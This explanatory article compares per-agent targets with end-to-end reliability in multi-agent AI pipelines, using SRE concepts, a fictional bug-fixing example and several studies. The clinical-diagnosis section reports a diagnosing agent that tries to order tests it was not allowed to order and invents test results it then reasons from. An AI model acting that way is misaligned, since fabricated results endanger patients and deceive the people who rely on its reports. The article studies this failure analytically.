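# Per-agent performance targets and end-to-end reliability in multi-agent AI systems

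## What per-agent and end-to-end targets measure

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents divide a task and pass results to one another. Each agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking steps and using tools, such as a code editor or a search engine. Companies that run these systems often give each agent its own target for success, speed or volume on its step. They may also set an end-to-end target for the finished task, as the user experiences it. The system can miss the end-to-end target even when every agent meets its own. Most of the vocabulary for describing this gap comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services dependable, where engineers met the same problem in ordinary software.

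In this fictional example, a company uses agents to fix reported software bugs. A planner reads each report and writes a repair plan. A coder changes the program, a tester writes and runs tests, a reviewer approves the change or sends it back, and a deployer releases it to users. The company receives 1,000 reports a month. Each agent has to succeed on 98% of the tasks that reach it, and the company wants 95% of all tasks to end in a working fix.

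### How agents divide the work

Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several language-model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by code. A context is the text a model can draw on when it takes its next step. Because the contexts are separate, the tester in the bug-fixing pipeline has only the information about the coder's work that it receives at the handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The coder hands over a set of changed files, but not its reasons for the changes unless the designers arranged for the handoff to include them.

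An orchestrator assigns work to agents and collects their results. It can be an ordinary program, as in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), where it runs the agents in a loop and manages their tasks and messages. It can also be an agent, as in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), where a language model directs seven others. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* reports two sets of scores, one for the whole system and one that includes the accuracy of single steps in the orchestrator's plan. A short program would be enough for the bug-fixing company, since its five agents always work in the same order.

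Other arrangements are looser. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five: one agent generates and another verifies; an orchestrator directs subagents; agents work as a team; agents communicate over a message bus; or agents read and write a shared store. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) reported that a popular coding tool had begun to let a lead agent delegate to teammates working in parallel. In Martin and colleagues' *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a much larger team of one lead agent and 999 helpers was given a list of 60 mathematical statements, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents claimed tasks through a shared database and submitted proofs to a common repository, where a grader (a program, model or person that judges whether an output is correct) checked each one. They finished in 28.7 hours.

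That team had an advantage few businesses share, because a computer can check a formal proof completely, and it also had a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with one another as peers.

Estimates of how common multi-agent systems are depend on what the survey asks. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 57% of organisations said they use agents for workflows with several stages, and 16% for processes that cross several teams. The 57% may include single-agent systems, since one agent can run a workflow with several stages, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in adoption because it sells the models. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* reports that three-quarters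 of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production, and multi-agent systems at scale are even rarer.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of how companies build agents, draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and 68% of the deployed agents in the survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A fixed pipeline like the bug-fixing one is therefore close to what companies were running, though step counts have probably risen since then because models have improved a great deal.

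It is unclear whether five agents are the right number for this job. Anthropic tried a similar team, with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and found that the agents used more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on coordination than on the work. Its guide recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write the tests. The guide gives no details of the experiment and predates the current models, so this is weak evidence against the design, but it does suggest that developers build pipelines like this one.

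### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Site reliability engineering (SRE) uses separate terms for what is measured, the target level, the promise made to customers and the amount of failure allowed. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in its first SRE book, distinguishes the first three.

A service-level indicator (SLI) is the measured quantity. For the pipeline, it could be the share of bug reports that end in a working fix. A service-level objective (SLO) is the level the indicator must reach over a stated period, here 95% in a month. If 930 of 1,000 reports in a month end in a working fix, the indicator is 93% and the company has missed its objective.

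A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to the objective. For example, the company might sell its bug-fixing to other firms under an SLA that refunds part of the fee in any month when it repairs fewer than 90% of the reported bugs. According to Google, if missing a target has no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO rather than an SLA. Google also recommends keeping the internal objective tighter than the advertised one. If the company aims for 95% internally but promises 90% in the contract, its engineers learn of trouble before the refunds start.

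An error budget is the share of failures an objective allows, or 100% minus the objective. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service that has a 99.9% objective and receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 3,000 of them. The bug-fixing company may fail 50 reports a month. Each agent, at 98%, may fail 20 of every 1,000 tasks it receives. If all five agents use their full budgets on different tasks, they fail about 96 in total, nearly twice the company's budget. The two sets of targets in this example therefore conflict even if every measurement is accurate.

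Google argues against a 100% reliability target because each further improvement costs more and helps users less. It adds that a team allowed no failures could never change its software, since change is the leading cause of outages.

### Deciding what to count

In its report on the SLO Adoption and Usage Survey, Google writes the indicator as good events divided by valid events, times 100%. Somebody has to decide which events count as good and which count as valid, and that decision can change the result more than a month of engineering work can.

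The denominator depends on which reports the company counts as valid. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 reports end in a working fix, which is 90%. The planner has set aside 60 reports as "not a bug", perhaps because they were duplicates or feature requests. If the company excludes those 60 as invalid, the rate becomes 900 out of 940, or 95.7%, and the company meets its objective. But if 30 of the 60 were real bugs that the planner misread, the correct rate is 900 out of 970, or 92.8%, and the company misses its objective. Google advises allowing only a few exclusions. Exclusions need extra care in a multi-agent system like this one because the planner, one of the agents being measured, decides which reports to exclude.

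Agents later in the pipeline are also measured on fewer tasks, because each agent's rate counts only the tasks it received. A report that the planner drops never reaches the coder, so it can't count against the coder's 98%. Only the end-to-end indicator covers everything that users sent in.

Google distinguishes an indicator's specification, the outcome that matters to users, from its implementation, the way someone measures that outcome. For example, "The bug is gone for the person who reported it" is a specification. A company could implement it by counting releases that finished without an error, by rerunning the steps that first triggered the bug, or by asking the person. Counting releases is easy but doesn't detect fixes that failed. Asking the person is the most accurate method, but it is slow and many people won't answer.

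AI services make this choice harder because a wrong answer often looks like a right one. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a conference talk on targets for Bloomberg's AI platform, gives an example objective of 99.9% successful requests. A request succeeds if the response carries no server-error code, so a fluent but entirely false answer counts as a success. The speakers list the correctness of model output as a separate issue, and counting error codes does not measure it.

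Targets can also measure things other than success. For pipelines that process data, Google suggests three indicators: correctness (whether the result is right), coverage (how much of the input was processed) and freshness (how recent the output is). A bug-fixing pipeline can fail on any of them. If 40 reports are stuck in a queue between the tester and the reviewer, 40 users are waiting even though no agent has failed a task.

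### Five successes and one failed task

A customer reports that invoices show the wrong tax. The coder fixes the calculation but puts the new version behind a settings switch that is off by default, so that someone can reverse the change quickly. The fix relies on the deployer to turn the switch on, but the deployer has no instructions about switches.

| Agent | Counts as a success when | What happened |
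|---|---|---|
| Planner | the plan identifies the fault and a suitable repair | The planner found the faulty tax calculation |
| Coder | the change follows the plan and the program builds | The coder wrote a correct calculation, behind a switch |
| Tester | the tests cover the change and pass | The tester turned the switch on and every test passed |
| Reviewer | a later check finds no defect that the review missed | The reviewer approved code that had no defect |
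| Deployer | the release finishes without an error | The deployer released the program with the switch off |

All five agents add a success to their records, and the customer's next invoice shows the wrong tax.

This case is based on one in Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, in which an early stage adds a field and depends on a later stage to process it. The later stage isn't set up to handle the field and discards it. Both stages report no problems, and the user never sees the data. The error is a wrong assumption in one stage's design about the other, so better scores at either stage would not expose it.

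An indicator can record success before the user gets what they asked for. *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE*, by Crous, Roth and Hurd, describes a service that counts a request to generate a report as successful once it enters a queue, whether or not the report ever appears. An average can also hide the complete failure of one kind of task. In another of their examples, 98% of writes to a database succeed, but failures in the other 2% prevent users from ever saving an email draft. Similarly, a coder with a 98% success rate could be failing on every bug in the payments code, if payments account for 20 of every 1,000 reports.

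Users run into such gaps. Hilton and Aknin (2019) write in *Tune up your SLI metrics* that Google labels some of its incident reviews "Customer found it first" because customers noticed the problem before monitoring gave engineers a clear sign of it.

### Why companies set per-agent targets anyway

A company still has decent reasons to keep the five per-agent targets alongside the end-to-end target that users care about.

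One reason to set per-agent targets is ownership. In a larger firm, separate teams look after the planner, the coder and the other agents, and the coder's team can't repair the deployer. For ordinary services, Google says that if an important user action depends on a component, the team that runs the component should own an objective for it that is at least as strict as the objective for the action. Such objectives let teams state what they need from one another. With only an end-to-end figure, the teams would argue over who was responsible for a bad month.

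Per-agent results also arrive sooner. The tester's results come back within minutes, but the customer with the tax problem may not see another invoice until the end of the month. Crous and colleagues put the delay for measurements inside a single service at seconds to a few minutes. End-to-end measurements usually come from batch jobs that run every few hours or once a day, because they join records from several systems. With agents the wait can be much longer. Pan and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied had no fast automatic signal of correctness, and that one team working on insurance approvals learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

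End-to-end testing is also more expensive. To test a new version of the coder by itself, the company can run it on 200 stored plans and pay for only one agent's work. To test the same change end to end, it must also run the downstream agents and have someone or something judge whether each bug is really gone. People often do this judging. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate deployed agents, 74% relied on human checking. Crous and colleagues say that building the measurement for a single end-to-end objective can take months of engineering, although they are reporting their experience at Google and give no figures.

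Google's guidance includes advice on component objectives, but its chapter on data pipelines warns that measuring each stage doesn't capture the customer's experience. Doing so may also force engineers to tighten the alerts on every component, which produces more alarms that have little to do with users. The advice and the warning are consistent if the end-to-end objective takes priority and the component objectives support it, which is roughly how *Implementing SLOs* presents the matter. Griffith and Furino likewise put client-facing objectives in one tier and measurements of the platform and the models in others. All of this comes from the working experience of engineers, most of them at one company, rather than from controlled comparisons, and most of it concerns services whose parts behave far more predictably than a language model does.

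## How the success rates of agents combine

If five agents each succeed 98% of the time, and a report ends in a working fix only when all five succeed, multiplying their success rates gives an end-to-end rate of 0.98^5, or 90.4%. About 96 in 1,000 reports would therefore fail.

Longer pipelines complete fewer tasks. If each agent succeeds 98% of the time, ten agents together complete 81.7% of tasks and twenty complete 66.8%. For five equally reliable agents to reach 95% together, each must succeed 99.0% of the time (the fifth root of 0.95), which means cutting its failure rate roughly in half, from 2%. Engineers of ordinary online services often set a stricter target, using a rule of thumb called the extra 9. Under this rule, a critical dependency, meaning a part whose failure makes the whole service fail, should fail only a tenth as often as the service is allowed to.

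### What the product rule takes for granted

Multiplying the agents' success rates gives the share of reports that every agent handles correctly. Of 1,000 reports, the planner gets 980 right. The coder turns 98% of those into correct changes, which leaves 960, and 904 remain after the deployer. This calculation doesn't require the agents' failures to be independent, but the coder's rate must be its success rate on the correct plans the planner actually delivers, with the planner's wording and omissions. The same applies to every agent after it.

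A company that tests its agents separately measures different success rates from those in the pipeline. Suppose the coder succeeds on 98% of the stored plans used to test it, which engineers wrote, but on only 94% of the planner's everyday plans, which are vaguer. The pipeline then completes 86.7% of its tasks, although every agent scored 98% in its own test. For the same reason, the agent with the best score on its own step may not be the best one for the pipeline.

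Separate tests also don't show how much the agents' failures overlap. Suppose the company tests each of the five agents on the same 1,000 reports, always with perfect input, and each fails on 20. If all five fail on the same 20 hard reports, the pipeline can complete 980. If no two fail on the same report, it can complete only 900. The five test results are the same in both cases, so on their own they show only that the end-to-end rate is between 90% and 98%.

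The calculation also uses each agent's own definition of success, so it would count the invoice with the wrong tax as a completed fix.

### Errors that later agents repair, pass on or transform

The product rule treats a task as lost once any agent gets it wrong. In practice a later agent sometimes puts the mistake right. For two agents, let p be the chance that the planner's plan is correct, a the chance that the coder produces a correct change from a correct plan, and r the chance that it produces one from a wrong plan. The chance of a correct change is then

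p × a + (1 − p) × r.

The product rule is the special case in which r is zero. With p and a both at 98%, the product is 96.0%. If the coder recovers from half of the planner's bad plans, the end-to-end success rate rises to 97.0%. An ordinary test of the coder contains no bad plans, so a team can only learn r by giving the coder bad plans and measuring how often it recovers.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with an error planted in what the agents received. They scored how much each agent's input and output changed, fitted a simple model of each agent's response, and chained these models together in the order the agents had run. The chained models predicted how strongly a planted error would disturb the final answer, with an average rank correlation of 0.84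 between predicted and observed effects. A regression that predicted the final effect directly had a correlation of 0.47. The experiment covered six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, all using Qwen models.

Per-agent measurements can apparently predict something about the whole system if they include how an agent responds to bad input. But the scores describe how far an error spreads, not how often tasks fail, so a company can't calculate an end-to-end success rate from them.

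Errors also change form as they pass from one agent to the next. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports: a researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated ratios, a writer turned them into prose and a reviewer checked it for consistency. They altered 346 of the extracted figures before the analyst received them. A false cost figure would become a false growth rate in the analyst's output, then a sentence about the company's difficulties in the writer's. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the output of each stage for suspicious claims, without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

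In another run of the chain, with no checks between the agents, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end. The other four in ten or so disappeared, some because an agent corrected them and others because the text no longer included the figure. A strict product rule would have counted all of these tasks as failures. The models were older and fairly small (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the errors were all altered numbers, so the exact percentages probably won't hold for a current system.

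Agents often fail to correct an error even when they have the evidence to do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the original error and finds a median of five recorded hops between that error and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error but that no agent used. The sample included only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents catch such errors. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines the same problem at a single handoff, where a downstream agent has enough evidence to correct a mistake but the mistake persists.

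### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

Two agents with the same 98% average success rate can behave differently when they repeat a task. For example, one coding agent might always fix 98% of bugs and always fail on the other 2%, while another has a 98% chance of success on each attempt at any bug. If both attempt every bug five times, the first succeeds all five times on 98% of the bugs. The second does so on 90.4%, because its chance of five successes in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, the same calculation as for five agents working in sequence.

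If one success in five attempts is enough, the order reverses. The second coder almost never fails all five, while the first still fails on the same 2% of bugs. Researchers write these two measures as pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) and pass@k (the chance that at least one does). A company can handle the first coder's failures by identifying those bugs and sending them to a person, and the second coder's by trying again, provided that something detects the failure.

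Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in real agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 questions in GAIA, which call for web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They left out 24 other airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to contain errors. Every agent attempted every task five times. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the model allowed it, and repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with faults in the agents' tools and with changed data formats.

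They calculated twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency bears most directly on per-agent targets. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the outcome was the same every time.

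That last feature makes the metric easy to misread. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that old, small model an accuracy of 20.5% on the airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.761, mostly because it fails the same tasks run after run. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page gives that much stronger model an accuracy of 60.3% but a consistency of 0.795, which is barely higher. Under the metric's formula, a score of 0.795 means between a fifth and a third of the tasks had mixed results over five runs. On those tasks, a single test run would have passed or failed more or less by luck.

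Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. The best agents are still fairly consistent. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study, the three most accurate agents succeed on 79% to 80% of tasks and have consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87.

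These figures come from the published version. The February 2026 preprint used a faulty formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero, and some of its agents could access the GAIA answers during the test. The team has since withdrawn the preprint's consistency scores.

The same study also found that most models coped well with tool failures, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This matters in a pipeline because the planner writes the coder's instructions and words them differently every time. A coder that is sensitive to wording would therefore have a lower success rate on the planner's live output than on a fixed set of stored plans.

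The study tested single agents rather than teams, so it can't show how inconsistency builds up along a pipeline. It also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and its 26 airline tasks are a small sample. For the company's targets, it still implies fairly directly that one run per task can establish the 98% success rate, but not whether the 2% of failures come from a fixed set of bugs or from chance.

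### Voting

If one agent at a step isn't reliable enough, a company can run three and take a vote. This suits some steps better than others. Two coders can write different changes that are both correct, so a program can't simply count matching answers. Reviewers, who either approve or reject, are easier. Suppose the company replaces its reviewer with three reviewers and a voter, the component that counts their verdicts. Then

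system failure = v + (1 − v) × F,

where v is the chance that the voter fails and F is the chance that at least two of the three reviewers are wrong.

If three reviewers each fail with probability f, independently of one another, the probability that at least two fail is F = 3f² − 2f³. At f = 2%, F is about 0.12%, so with a perfect voter the step fails about one-seventeenth as often as it did with a single reviewer. But the step also fails whenever the voter does, however many reviewers there are. If the voter fails 2% of the time, the step fails 2.1% of the time, which is slightly worse than with a single reviewer, even though the company pays for three.

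Even with a perfect voter, the end-to-end success rate rises only from 90.4% to 92.1%, because the other four agents each still succeed 98% of the time. The company would have to make similar changes at several steps to reach 95%.

A majority vote can also be less reliable than its best reviewer. If one reviewer fails 1% of the time and the other two fail 20%, the two weaker reviewers will both be wrong in 4% of cases and will outvote the best one in nearly all of them. In total, the vote fails 4.3% of the time, about four times as often as the best reviewer alone.

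All of this assumes that failures are independent, which is a strong assumption for AI agents. Three reviewers may run on the same model, or on different models trained on much of the same text. They usually share the same instructions and always share the same input. If the planner has misread the customer's report, all three reviewers will compare the code with the wrong plan. This is a common-cause failure, the engineering term for one fault that makes several parts fail together.

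The beta-factor model is a standard way to include shared causes of failure in the calculation. It assumes that some fraction of the best agent's failures hit all the agents at once, and that the rest of each agent's failures are independent. If a quarter of the reviewers' 2% failure rate has a shared cause, all three fail together on 0.5% of tasks, and the vote fails on 0.57%, nearly five times the rate under full independence. If all of the best agent's failures have a shared cause, the vote can never be more reliable than that agent.

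### A vote on chemical hazards

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to a working pipeline. Its agents find a chemical substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, capture the page as images and read off the official hazard statements. The researchers replaced the last agent, the reader, with three readers built on different models and a voter that kept each hazard statement reported by a majority. They tested nine substances, ten times with each reader, on saved copies of the pages. An answer was correct only if the whole set of statements matched the official record.

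| Arrangement | Wrong answers in the test | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent (GPT-5-mini) | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Worst agent (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the three agents | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimated rates are ranges because the statistical method requires a starting assumption about how often agents fail, and the researchers tried many assumptions. The ranges don't include sampling error, and they assume that four-fifths of the substances in real use would be the harder kind, with two or more hazard statements.

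The three readers gave 37 wrong answers between them, and the vote masked 36, but the best agent, GPT-5-mini, gave none. A company that used GPT-5-mini alone would have done at least as well in this test, with about a third of the calls. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that a team should compare a vote with its best single agent, not with the average one. This assumes that the team knows which agent is best. If it doesn't, a vote protects it from relying on the worst one.

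The vote failed once, because of a fallback rule that nobody had modelled. The server behind the Gemini reader returned an error, and the voter then required the two remaining readers to agree. One of them had omitted a hazard statement, so the voter dropped the statement. Such a fallback runs rarely, and a team that tests only the normal case will never measure it.

The table assumes that the voter itself fails once in 1,000 tasks. The researchers also calculated that if the voter failed on 5% of tasks, the predicted failure rate of the vote would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. That is roughly the middle agent's own failure rate, so most of the benefit of voting would be lost. Raising the share of common-cause failure to its maximum had less effect, moving the top of the range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This is partly because the model limits shared failures to the best agent's failure rate,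 which was very low.

The test used only nine substances, and repeating each one ten times adds little because the agents mostly gave the same kind of answer each time. The middle agent's seven failures all came from one substance, and the worst agent's 30 came from three. The vote masked nearly all of these failures because they happened to fall on different substances. With so few substances, there was a 4 in 7 chance of seeing no overlap by luck. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and the best agent became so wide that they overlapped almost entirely. The researchers also chose the substances by hand, and the models may have known some of the answers from training. The case illustrates how the formula works and where a vote can fail, but it doesn't establish how much a vote would gain in another system.

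### Teams against single agents

In a larger experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams do better than one agent on the whole task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, covering nine models and six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some discussion between the agents. All arrangements had the same tools, prompts and total token budget.

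The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news, without either waiting for the other. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Each step in that task depended on the last, and a single agent could finish some tasks in three moves. The teams used up their budget on unnecessary subtasks. On average across all the results, teams changed performance by −0.3%.

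The benchmark closest to the bug-fixing company's work is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. All four kinds of team did worse on it than the single agent, by 2% to 15% in relative terms. Each configuration was tested on only 20 problems, so the small differences are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplified errors, and this is the result that people are most likely to quote.

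| Arrangement | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |

The 17.2 figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' traces (the linked records of every step and message). It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. From the averages in the table, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams, the ratio is almost exactly 1.

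Amplification also did not predict performance. Its coefficient was close to zero (p = 0.658) in the researchers' regression, which related success rates to the properties of models, tasks and teams. Differences in efficiency and overhead explained the results better. In the table, decentralised teams likewise had more amplification than centralised ones but a slightly higher success rate. These results don't prove that the spread of errors is harmless, because the regression had only five amplification values, one per arrangement for all six benchmarks. Still, the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 is weak grounds for expecting a central checker to lead to far more finished tasks.

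The study's best-supported finding is that adding agents tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because the token budget was fixed, so each added agent left fewer tokens for the others. A company that adds an agent usually also adds money to run it, so the threshold may be different in practice. The study's models also date from 2025 or earlier. In a small follow-up on web research with newer models, a team of independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but better with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

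### When an added checker helps

Suppose the company adds a checker at the end of its pipeline. Of every 1,000 reports, 904 arrive there with a working fix and 96 without. The checker catches half of the failures (48) and wrongly rejects 5% of the good fixes (45). The checker's value depends on what happens to the rejected work.

If the company just holds the fix back, users receive 859 working fixes instead of 904, and the end-to-end rate falls to 85.9%. Fewer bad fixes get out, and 94.7% of the released ones now work. That may be a good trade-off for a payments system, but it leaves the system further from a target of 95% of all reports.

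If the pipeline retries the rejected tasks, the result depends on whether the agents fail on the same bugs every time. If failures are random, a second attempt succeeds about 90% of the time, so retrying repairs 43 of the 48 failures and spoils about 4 of the 45 good fixes, which brings the total to 943. If the agents always fail on the same bugs, retrying repairs nothing and the total stays at 904, but a person could still review the 48 failures the checker flagged, along with 45 false alarms. The company could therefore use the repeated runs that Rabanser and colleagues recommend to find out whether a checker with automatic retries is worth building.

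Singh and Pawar tested where to place checks in their financial chain. With no check, 60.7% of planted errors survived. A check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. They conclude that timing matters more than method, but part of the difference comes from the chance to correct errors rather than the position of the checks, because the checks between agents passed corrections to the next agent and the final check had no later agent to pass them to. The checks also compared the agents' figures with reference values that the researchers already had, and companies seldom have such values.

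Their results also show common-cause failure among checkers. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently, at the rates measured for each one, they would have caught about 89% together. The checks were copies of the same program, so the second and third mostly caught what the first had caught. Catching an error wasn't always enough, because in 87 of 266 cases the next agent left the corrected figure out of its work.

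A checker's knowledge seems to matter more than the number of checkers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers that an agent can verify. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to find the agent that most needed help, then gave it retrieved documents about the question rather than another opinion. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and token use rose by 16%.

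The wrong tax on the customer's invoice fits this pattern. Two more reviewers would have read the same code, found no defect and also voted to approve it. A checker that opened the released program and produced an invoice would have found the switch turned off.

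## What goes wrong when one agent hands work to another

The tax fix went wrong between two agents that had each done their own step correctly. Picking the best model for each step, as a company might do to reduce such failures, can make the whole system perform worse. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested several models at each step of medical diagnosis and combined the best one from each. Nearly every other combination they tested performed better than this one.

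### A system built from the best parts

The study's 2,400 patients had all come to the emergency department of a Boston hospital with abdominal pain. Each turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis or diverticulitis (inflammation of the appendix, the pancreas, the gallbladder or pouches in the colon wall). The researchers divided diagnosis into three roles. A gatherer read the patient's history and ordered examinations, laboratory tests and scans. An interpreter marked each laboratory value as high, normal or low. A diagnosing agent then ranked the likely conditions. A separate model looked up the requested results in the patient's record.

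The researchers used 20 cases to develop the prompts and split the rest into two halves of 1,190 each. On the first half, eight models each did the whole job alone, and the researchers scored them on every role. GPT-4.1 was the best interpreter, with 85.4% of laboratory values right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best at diagnosis, with 78.0%. GPT-4o was the best gatherer. The gathering score was the share of guideline-recommended kinds of test that the model ordered (its coverage), divided by the average number of tests per patient. A model can score well on that ratio by ordering very few tests, so the researchers considered only models with coverage above 0.5.

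They then ran eight single agents and 26 three-agent systems on the second half. The system built from the three winners diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best three-agent system and 75.6% for the best single agent. It scored well on the individual steps, beating 80% of the other three-agent systems on gathering and 76% on interpretation, but it beat only 8% of them on diagnosis.

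### From missing tests to invented results

The problems began when the gatherer stopped too early. It ordered 1.7 laboratory tests per patient, while the gatherer in the best system ordered more than four. Its model, GPT-4o, had a coverage of 0.64 when the researchers chose it but 0.46 in the finished system, which was below their own cut-off. They judged that it had finished without essential information in 84 of the 1,190 cases (7.1%), particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis.

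Once the gathering agent announced that it was done, the case passed permanently to the diagnosing agent. The diagnosing agent could read the entire conversation, but it wasn't allowed to order tests and couldn't send the case back. It tried to order tests anyway in 165 cases (13.9%). It also made up test results in 165 cases and reasoned from them. In the best system, the diagnosing agent tried to order tests in nine cases and made up results in five (0.4%).

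Suppose a patient has pain in the upper abdomen and the gatherer orders only a physical examination and a blood count. The diagnosing agent asks for a scan and receives nothing, but writes that the scan shows an inflamed pancreas. It then puts pancreatitis at the top of its list of diagnoses, which looks exactly like a list based on a real scan.

Bedi and colleagues also examined the 174 patients whom the best system diagnosed correctly and the best-parts system did not. The best-parts system failed in 81 of these cases because it invented results, in 63 because it gathered too little information, and in 30 for other reasons.

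Early stopping can't fully explain the invented results, though. The researchers judged the gathering insufficient in only 84 cases, so in at least 81 of the 165 cases where the diagnosing agent invented results, they considered the information gathered sufficient. Gemini was chosen to diagnose based on its performance working alone, when it could order any tests it wanted. In the team, it received a much smaller set of tests chosen by another model, and its habit of ordering more may have carried over.

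### How well the finding stands up

An obvious objection is that the result reflects a poor metric and has little to do with handoffs. The researchers chose the gatherer by its gathering score, which had no correlation with correct diagnosis across all the systems (rho = −0.057, p = 0.748). The study's raw results allow a partial test of this objection, because several systems differ from the best-parts system in only one agent.

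| Gatherer | Interpreter | Diagnosing agent | Coverage | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (best parts) | 0.46 | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o (best system) | 0.71 | 77.4% |

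Replacing the gatherer alone adds five points or more, which supports the objection. But in the top three rows, which share a gatherer and an interpreter, the diagnosing agents rank in the reverse of the order their own scores predicted. Gemini had scored 78.0% at diagnosis, and Claude and Llama about 75% each, yet Gemini came last when working from GPT-4o's thin files. Gemini's score measured correct diagnoses directly rather than by proxy, but on cases where Gemini gathered its own information, and it didn't carry over to cases where another model did the gathering.

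Bedi and colleagues suggest another cause, that models from different families have different communication styles and misinterpret one another's output. Systems with three different models had a lower median accuracy than systems with two (71.2% against 74.8%), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, four of the six systems with three different models used GPT-4o as the gatherer, compared with two of the 12 systems with two, so files with too little information could explain the gap just as well as communication styles.

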